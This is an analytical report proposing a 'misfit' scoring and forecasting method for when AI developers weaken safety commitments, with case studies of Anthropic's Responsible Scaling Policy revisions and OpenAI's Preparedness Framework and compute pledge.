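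Anthropic would score 2 for need for money on the evidence of its October 2026 prospectus alone. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and owes much of that regardless of demand. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments.

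However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With that much slack, a few weeks' delay would hardly threaten its ability to make a payment. The scorer should keep the score of 2, because Anthropic does need to grow, and record the slack separately.

A prospectus is also written for investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) found that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages listed risks, including existential ones. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is not evidence that the company will spend money on reducing the danger. Developers that are private or, like Google DeepMind, part of a larger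 company usually reveal less about their models' finances. A scorer might therefore find more misfit at a listed developer simply because more of it is visible.

Safety can both attract and repel customers. When Anthropic limited access to a powerful model to a group of industry partners, a professor told Fortune (Nolan, 2026) that the project was good for the company's brand as well as for safety. But Nolan also reports that President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. The scorer has to ask which customers care about the particular commitment, because a general reputation for safety may not protect that commitment.

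### Structure

| What scores 2 | Public source | How the source can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping a release:** only the people responsible for launching a model can stop it | Safety framework | Nobody may ever have used a formal veto |
| **Reporting line:** the safety testers report to the head of product | Staff announcements, news reports | A company can change reporting lines without announcing it |
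| **Rewriting the policy:** executives can do it alone | The framework's rules on revisions | A board may approve whatever executives propose |
| **Outside consent:** nobody outside the company has to agree | Framework, company charter, agreements with regulators | The outside body may share members with the company |

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), a case study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, gives some support for these items. It describes how ethical oversight can remain in place but lose influence, for example when reviewers can only advise or several departments share responsibility. It draws on company documents and public reports, so it suggests what to look for but not how to weight each item.

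Formal rules can understate or overstate an outsider's power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would score 1 for outside consent to changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because the board must consult the Trust but doesn't need its agreement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) suggests that the Trust has more influence than this score reflects, because it can generally elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

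A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, but according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The site is hostile to OpenAI, but anyone can check the count.

Some structure items may not distinguish between developers. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. If almost every developer scores 2 on an item, it can't help predict which will erode a commitment. The scorer should drop such an item, but only before seeing the outcomes.

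### Resourcing

Here a developer scores 0 if it supplies at least 90% of what is needed, 1 if it supplies at least half but less than 90%, and 2 if it supplies less than half. Cedar supplies well below half of both the staff and the test time needed, so it scores 2 for each.

| Resource | Public source | How the source can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Staff profiles, job advertisements | Job titles reveal little about what people do, and contractors may not appear |
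| **Computing power** | Company statements, accounts | A total for "safety" may include ordinary product work |
| **Security** | Audit certificates, incident reports | A certificate may not cover theft of model weights by a skilled attacker |
| **Test time** | Reports on new models, outside testers' reports | Testers may have had an earlier version of the model or limited access |

Few commitments are as precise as Cedar's. Anthropic's policy, for example, makes one official responsible for overseeing the allocation of "sufficient resources". For a commitment this vague, the scorer has to estimate the resources needed, perhaps by asking outside testers how long a proper evaluation takes, and publish the estimate with the score.

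The supply can be just as hard to find. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, but that figure does not show how much went to safety. Developers' own descriptions are weak evidence, even when detailed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the company's new risk reports and safety roadmap but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting. A statement from an outside laboratory of when it received a model, and in what form, would be better evidence.

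### From scores to a probability

For strategy and structure, the group score is the average of the four items. For resourcing, it is the highest of the four, because spare computing power cannot make up for missing testers.

| | Cedar's situation | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Sells mainly its newest models (2), must raise money next year (2), is slightly ahead of rivals (1), attracted some staff through its safety record (1) | 1.5 |
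| Structure | The head of safety can delay a release but the chief executive can override this (1), the head of safety reports to the chief executive (0), executives can rewrite the policy alone (2), an outside panel must be consulted (1) | 1.0 |
| Resourcing | Staff (2), computing power (0), security (1), test time (2) | 2.0 |

The misfit score, M, is the profile deviation from an ideal of zero, with equal weights:

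M = √((strategy² + structure² + resourcing²) / 3)

For Cedar this is √((1.5² + 1² + 2²) / 3), or 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 2. Burton and colleagues found that additional misfits did not lower profits further, so the scorer should also publish an alternative that uses only the highest group score, which is 2 for Cedar. Comparing both versions with later results can show which predicts better.

A logistic formula turns the score into a probability, p, that the developer will weaken, remove or relocate the commitment within twelve months:

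p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = a + b(M − 1) + cT

T is the number of timing signals, which the next part explains. The variable z can take any value, and the formula converts it to a probability, p, between 0 and 1. When z is 0, p is 0.5.

The other letters are constants that a researcher would normally estimate from past cases. There are too few cases to do that here, so this example uses guesses: a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0.5. With these values, a commitment with a middling misfit of 1 and no timing signals has a 27% chance of eroding within the year. Each extra point of misfit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each timing signal multiplies them by about 1.6.

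The twelve revisions that Zhu traced allow a rough check on the 27%. Adding up Zhu's counts shows that developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of the commitments in the earlier versions. The chance of such a change to a commitment in any one year should be lower, because a developer may not revise its framework that year or may change very little. The twelve exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up text. When Zhu examined one of those separately, only five of its 61 commitments had changed materially.

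With no timing signals, Cedar's z is −1 + 0.55 = −0.45, which gives a probability of 39%.

### Signs that a revision is near

Misfit can last for years, so the formula also counts four events that might bring a revision forward.

**The model is close to a capability threshold.** This is probably the most useful signal, because commitments become harder to keep near a threshold. It appears when a developer reports that it can't rule out that its model has a dangerous ability. Public forecasts such as *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* can give earlier warning, but only if people agree where the threshold is. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the company's High threshold for hacking "pretty vague".

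**The developer plans a funding round or stock market listing within six months.** Investors may dislike a commitment that could delay sales. According to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary on a financial news site, Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, the same month that it replaced its main pledge to pause. But a developer that raises money constantly will almost always show this signal, so this one coincidence is weak evidence.

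Companies can also reverse their plans to go public. In June 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had filed to do so. By September, OpenAI had ruled out going public that year, a decision that The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked to safety. Going public might also protect a commitment for a while, since a company that has just described its safety policies to investors could face awkward questions if it changed them.

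**A rival releases a stronger model or loosens its own framework.** Some policies openly provide for this. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its framework to allow the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead in highly capable models. If a rival caught up, that promise would lapse under its own terms, so the scorer should not count the lapse as erosion. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

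**The developer reorganises the team that carries out the commitment.** This is easier to check when a framework names the team. The first version of OpenAI's framework, for instance, made its Preparedness team responsible for the technical work and for maintaining the framework. A reorganisation can strengthen a team, so it should count only if the team loses its leader, its staff or its independence. A loss that has already raised the staff score should not count again here.

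Suppose Cedar's early tests put its model close to the threshold and the company is about to raise money. These two signals bring z to −1 + 0.55 + 1 = 0.55 and raise the probability from 39% to 63%. If Cedar's misfit were a middling 1, the same signals would give 50%. A test would have to justify the additional 13 percentage points that come from Cedar's misfit.

### Defining the event

The scorer should publish the scores, the constants and the sources before the twelve months begin, and not change them afterwards. The forecast also needs a definition of erosion that is hard to dispute. One option is to quote the commitment in full and ask whether, by a stated date, the developer will publish a framework that weakens, removes or relocates it, with Zhu's test used to judge whether the change is material.

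That test seems fairly reliable. When Zhu had a language model code all the commitments three more times, the runs agreed closely on what had happened to each one (at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But only Zhu coded them by hand. Failure to carry out a commitment should count as a separate event, because evidence of it may take years to appear.

A public forecasting question shows the problem with a loose definition. In *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, on the site Manifold, traders put the chance at 11% that the security commitments Anthropic had in October 2023 would make it pause for at least a month. The person running it said that if Anthropic dropped those commitments, the question would resolve as No unless the new ones were roughly stricter overall. A No could therefore mean that Anthropic met its commitments in time or that it abandoned them, which are opposite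 outcomes for a study of erosion.

Another question, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, depends on a safety level from Anthropic's earlier policy. The current policy no longer bases its recommendations on those levels, so the question may never have a clear answer.

The word "pause" is also ambiguous. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* lists a related question, at 16%, on whether OpenAI would voluntarily pause capabilities research before 2027. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra would count only if a pause doesn't have to cover the whole company.

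jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pause training because of dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three, so the results tell us little about how the developers differ. None of these questions is about whether a developer will weaken a specific commitment. If someone posted such a question for each commitment in the test, misfit scores could also be compared with the crowd's forecasts.

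### Beating the base rate

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Cedar's 63% would score 0.37² = 0.14 if the commitment eroded and 0.63² = 0.40 if it survived. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

In nine of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, the developer weakened, removed or relocated most of the existing commitments that it materially changed. A forecaster who had said 75% every time would have scored:

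(9 × 0.25² + 3 × 0.75²) / 12 = 0.19

This is a base-rate forecast, which uses only how often something happens and ignores the particular developer. If misfit scores can't produce more accurate forecasts, there is no reason to collect them.

The score of 0.19 is slightly too favourable, because nobody could have known the 75% figure before seeing the record. Forecasting each revision from the other eleven worsens the score to 0.22. A fair test would fix the base rate on the same day as the misfit scores and apply both to future revisions.

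Twelve revisions is also a small sample. If one of the nine had gone the other way, the score for always predicting 75% would have risen by 0.04. If a misfit score did better than that constant prediction by less than 0.04, the difference might be due to a single company's decision.

Forecasting individual commitments gives more data and a baseline that is easier to beat. About 43% of commitments eroded in the revisions Zhu traced, so always forecasting 43% would have scored about 0.245, barely better than always forecasting 50%. But commitments in the same framework tend to change together. The share that eroded ranged from 2% in one of xAI's revisions to 81% in Anthropic's largest. Sixty forecasts about one developer may therefore contain little more information than one.

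Researchers could compare commitments within the same framework to see whether those with higher misfit erode more often. This would mainly test the effect of resourcing, which can differ greatly between a promise to test models and a promise to publish a report. A developer's need for money and its reporting lines are much the same for all its commitments, so testing their effects requires comparing developers, and there are only about a dozen.

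For the same commitments and dates, the scorer should also make the simple forecast, based on outside checks and past breaches. The scorer should then compare the Brier scores of the simple and misfit forecasts.

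## Anthropic's revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since first publishing it in September 2023. The early versions committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, when its misfit was high by the scoring method above. Nine months later it delayed a training run, although the policy did not clearly require it to. Fit theory explains the delay less easily than the removal.

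### The commitment to pause, version by version

Anthropic described the early policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" (quoted by GovAI) unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. The policy sorted these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place or stop.

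The commitment always had an exception. The 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

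The 2024 version also allowed interim measures, quicker safeguards meant to give the same protection until the full set was ready. These softened the commitment without replacing it. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic removed some figures in the same revision. The first policy had required tests to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in a model's scale. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. Dropping the figure was probably a fair correction, but it is also what we would expect from a developer that lacks the tools to keep a specific promise.

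The table follows the policy through all nine versions.

| Version | Effective date | The commitment to pause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic commits to pause if safeguards are not ready | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Stays, with a wider exception and interim measures | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Stays | New thresholds; Anthropic drops a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
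| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stays | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic removes it | Roadmap, risk reports and limited external review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
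| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No change | Revised threshold for automated research; fewer staff receive unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards as a commitment, but security strong enough to keep well-resourced states from stealing its models became a recommendation. According to GovAI, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards under the old policy and could lower them if its rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

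The new version also added several commitments:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" but promises to report whether it meets them.
- **Risk reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too, the board and the Trust must approve the report.
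- **External review.** An independent expert must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.
- **Conditions for delay.** Anthropic will delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is the case mentioned earlier, in which it has a significant lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all competitors with such models can show this and Anthropic can't.

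These conditions do not commit Anthropic to delay if its competitors are close behind and have poor safeguards. Yet Anthropic considered that situation likely enough to rewrite the policy for it.

The definition of "highly capable" also matters, because it determines when Anthropic must seek external review and when it must delay. In version 3.0, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic explained that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were making research dramatically faster but overall progress was steady or slowing, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But a developer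 can weaken several commitments at once by changing a definition, and anyone who compares only the commitments will miss the change.

Anthropic has carried out at least some of the new commitments. It published a *Risk Report* in August 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it also completed a goal that was due in January 2027. The goal was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Early completion may mean that the roadmap motivated people, as Anthropic hoped, or that the goal was not very demanding.

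### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that it cannot make AI safe alone. It says that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped that crossing a threshold under the old policy would be a clear event that would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded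 that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the rewrite. His personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), is more revealing than the announcement. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause that might last years.

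This was already affecting how staff judged the evidence. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had judged unreasonably, though an Anthropic employee is not the best judge of that.

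Karnofsky also argues that the old policy was making safety work worse. The ASL-3 standard for preventing misuse succeeded, he says, because it was ambitious but achievable, and it led many departments to cooperate on filters they might otherwise have neglected. The higher standards were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements. In security, the focus on stopping thieves from copying model weights may have drawn effort away from duller protections that work against more kinds of attack. If so, removing the old commitment was partly a correction.

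GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.
- It could drop the commitment openly and add other measures.

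They preferred the last option. The options closely match the three repairs in the cheapest-repair rule. For Anthropic, the cost of funding the required security was close to unlimited, because no amount of money could buy it in time. The match is not evidence for the rule, since the revision was public before the rule existed.

GovAI also pointed out that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum staff or budget for its roadmap goals. Such a commitment would have dealt directly with resourcing, and outsiders could have checked it.

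### The critics' case

Critics mostly accept that the old commitment was unrealistic, but they object that Anthropic let people rely on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company "to a mast" on more than a dozen occasions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky was surprised that people had given so few specific examples of who had promised what, but he had already conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally.

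Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, noted that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. People may find it easier to break a promise they did not make. If so, a change of staff could make erosion more likely even if the organisation's misfit stays the same. Karnofsky's financial interests matter too. One commenter pointed out that he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both stood to gain from a flotation.

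Habryka's reply also contains something close to a forecast. Habryka recalled repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that nobody could achieve security against state-backed hackers in time, and that people should expect the company to change the requirement before it had to meet it. The employees dismissed this, and some said Habryka lacked the expertise to judge. The argument rested almost entirely on resourcing, and Habryka could make it without knowing Anthropic's finances or reporting lines.

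We only have Habryka's recollection, written after the event, although he names someone who could confirm it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also claimed to have been right that the policy was empty, and a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *A Matter of Trust* asked where he had said so in advance. Anyone who wants credit for predicting erosion, with or without a misfit score, should be able to show where they predicted it beforehand.

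### Anthropic's misfit before February 2026

The table below applies the twelve-item method to the commitment to pause, as things stood just before version 3.0. Some of the evidence comes from the day of the revision or later, which a real test would exclude. The scores are this report's own.

| | Anthropic's situation | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Sells mainly its newest models (2), depends on raising money (2), has rivals close behind (2), attracts staff through its safety record (0) | 1.5 |
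| Structure | The chief executive shares release decisions with an official responsible for the policy (1), the testers' reporting line is unclear (0 or 2), the board approves changes that executives propose (1), the board must consult the Trust but does not need its consent (1) | 0.75 or 1.25 |
| Resourcing | Security falls far short of what the higher levels require (2), and the highest item sets the group score | 2.0 |

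The misfit score is therefore:

M = √((1.5² + 0.75² + 2²) / 3) = 1.51

If the unclear item scores 2 instead of 0, M is 1.61. Two timing signals were present. Anthropic was raising money, and on 10 February it had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold. With the constants guessed earlier, the chance of erosion within a year is between 62% and 65%. The alternative version, which uses only the highest group score, raises it to 73%.

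A forecaster who gave those figures in advance would have done better than one who relied on the 43% base rate. But this commitment is in the example because it eroded, so the comparison isn't evidence for the method. The calculation does show that the misfit was mainly in resourcing, which contributes more than half of the total inside the square root. Habryka reached the same conclusion from resourcing alone.

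Structure is the most puzzling part. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, and the Trust exists to protect that purpose. These arrangements lower the misfit score, but Anthropic still removed the commitment, perhaps because the arrangements protect the mission and not any particular promise. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would make the world less safe. A director who believed this and cared only about the mission would have voted to remove the commitment. Scorers should therefore ask whether the people who control a policy believe in the specific commitment, as well as whether they can resist commercial pressure.

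### Whether the commitment went before it would bind

Anthropic deliberately removed the commitment before it had to pause. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last possible moment, which he thought "could be relatively soon", would set a worse example to other developers.

How close Anthropic was to triggering its commitments depends on the threshold. The notice of 10 February concerned a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced it with a higher threshold. The timing looks very convenient, but the obligation would not have been very burdensome, because Anthropic had just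 published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model that covered some of the same material. The more burdensome obligation, to pause if security was inadequate, applied to thresholds that might have been up to two years away.

If a particular model had prompted the revision, Karnofsky's campaign for it should have started when that model appeared, not a year earlier. A long campaign fits better with a misfit that managers could see coming. It also favours the cheapest-repair rule over Donaldson's original cycle, in which performance has to fall first, because Anthropic had not yet lost ground by pausing while others went ahead. But Karnofsky did complain of daily harm to the company's planning, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

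A smaller revision in May 2025 is a clearer case of a change just before a deadline. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard the same month it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into operation. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the safeguards had to stop, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, not an employee stealing one. Karnofsky recalled that some staff had thought they were supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. The revision may have been sensible, but it removed a requirement that Anthropic would have struggled to meet.

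### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record. Under the prospectus, the Trust can generally elect most of the board, but the company had also told investors that it needed to increase its revenue quickly, which made this seem a bad time to slow down.

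Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had done so. The company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In the passage on training, reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

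The policy did not clearly require any of this. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to delay only if it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model, and either it had a clear lead or its competitors could all show that their own models were safe. In other cases, Anthropic had said only that it "would strongly consider pausing". However, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported on the day of the flotation that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic also believed it had a clear lead, the delay may have been compulsory, although Amodei presented it as voluntary.

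How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, but noted that this was probably a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because Anthropic's next model may arrive six weeks late while its researchers keep developing better methods.

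Lifland thought a different measure would matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland's model suggests that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Fit theory would not have led us to expect the delay. Anthropic still depended on new models and had close rivals, and its written commitment to pause was gone. There are at least three ways to account for what it did:

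- **Slack.** With another $81 billion, Anthropic could afford six weeks. This is plausible, but nobody scored its slack beforehand.
- **A more manageable task.** Six weeks of security work is achievable, unlike protection against every state. Under the cheapest-repair rule, a developer should be willing to take precautions that cost it little. Lifland's estimate supports this explanation, and Amodei's description of the cost counts against it.
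- **A change of mind.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had written in September that the events of the previous few months showed a need to slow down. The argument therefore came before the flotation. A score for strategy, structure and resources would not register a chief executive's new belief until it changed one of them.

The delay is also the reverse of decoupling, because Anthropic's practice was stricter than its written policy. The loss of the pause commitment is therefore a weaker guide to how the company will behave than its critics feared. Karnofsky wrote in February that no leading developer would slow down significantly because of a policy of this kind. The delay is consistent with that claim, because Anthropic presented the delay as a choice.

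Amodei still wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". But in the same essay he called for government to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the commitment Anthropic had dropped, except that it would bind every developer. The proposal makes it more plausible that Anthropic objected to acting alone, since a company that merely wanted fewer restrictions would have little reason to ask for this one.

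Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time. Until Anthropic writes them into its policy, it can end them without weakening any published commitment, and comparing versions of the policy would not reveal the change.

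## OpenAI's safety teams, computing pledge and Preparedness Framework

Anthropic publicly removed its commitment to pause, so anyone could compare the wording before and after. Erosion of OpenAI's safety commitments has been harder to trace. The company reportedly failed to supply computing power it had promised to a safety team, but that promise was never part of its safety framework. It also disputes a report that it disbanded the team that used to run the framework. Yet in August 2026 OpenAI slowed its most advanced research, partly because the framework required it.

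### The computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded because the amount did not grow as OpenAI secured more computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 units two years later. It would still have owed the team only 20 units, or 2% of the new total. The pledge also had no timetable, so OpenAI could have supplied five units a year, or almost nothing until 2027, without clearly breaking it.

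Fortune later reported that the team never got the computing power it had been promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The same article, published in October, reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August.

A shortage of hardware can't fully explain the failure, since the pledge covered computing power that OpenAI had already secured. To keep the pledge, managers had to decide that the team needed this computing power more than other projects did. That choice would probably have been expensive while demand for AI products was booming, just as time spent on safety costs a mine more when metal prices are high.

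The pledge is the clearest case of poor resourcing at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that misfit predicts erosion. The missing computing power was both the misfit and the broken promise, so it could help predict only a later event, such as the end of the team. Conflict with Sam Altman, the chief executive, could also explain that event. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and The Decoder linked the departures of at least seven safety staff to a reported loss of trust in him.

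### From the beta to version 2

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, while the Superalignment team still existed. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

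Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. The table compares some of the commitments in the two versions. The last column is this report's judgement, based on the wording, and not OpenAI's description.

| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical threshold for hacking | The model can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | It can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stronger, because a model reaches it sooner |
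| Misaligned models used inside OpenAI | One sentence, on critical risks | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High hacking ability | Stronger |
| Risks covered | Include persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons | Persuasion moves to other policies; nuclear and radiological weapons become research topics | Weaker |
| Testing during training | Includes a test whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk during development | Weaker |
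| Outside checks | Independent experts audit the evaluations | Outsiders test models if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | Weaker |
| External research and government access | OpenAI will "continue to enable" both for model releases | No equivalent promise | Removed |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | OpenAI "deprioritizes" them | Removed |

OpenAI's list of twelve key changes in version 2 included the end of the drills and the new treatment of persuasion. It omitted the removal of the promise on external access and the looser terms for outside checks, two of the changes that most affect whether outsiders can check OpenAI's work.

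One of OpenAI's stated reasons is close to misfit. It wrote that it could now release better models "more often than ever", and therefore needed tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". In Donaldson's terms, the old procedures no longer suited the strategy, so OpenAI changed them. Automated tests are not necessarily worse, and version 2 provides for slower investigations to check them. But OpenAI did not, at least in the framework, consider releasing models less often.

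OpenAI may also have changed its practice before it changed the text. A few days before version 2 appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its safety practices were still rigorous and called the description unfair. If the report was right, OpenAI changed in the same order as the liberal arts colleges, which usually changed what they taught before changing their names.

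The new hacking threshold is harder to explain with fit theory. OpenAI made it easier for a model to count as Critical, and sixteen months later Astra counted as Critical. Astra might not have met this threshold under the beta's wording, although it could still have qualified under an alternative test that did not change. A company that was only trying to escape inconvenient commitments would have kept the old wording.

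### If a rival has weaker safeguards

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its requirements only if:

- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
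- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this

Fortune reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The argument for it is that if criminals would switch to the rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards would lose it customers without preventing many attacks.

A small increase in risk can look harmless to each company separately. Suppose a rival's model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. OpenAI might estimate that relaxing its own safeguards would raise the chance to only 3.1%, and decide the difference was not meaningful. If nine more developers did the same, the chance would reach about 4%. The requirement to stay more careful than the rival would not prevent this, because it only stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer.

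Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it does not use the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff that reviews the evidence before a release, considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Version 2's three conditions do not apply to this judgement, so the public might never learn that a rival's carelessness had affected it.

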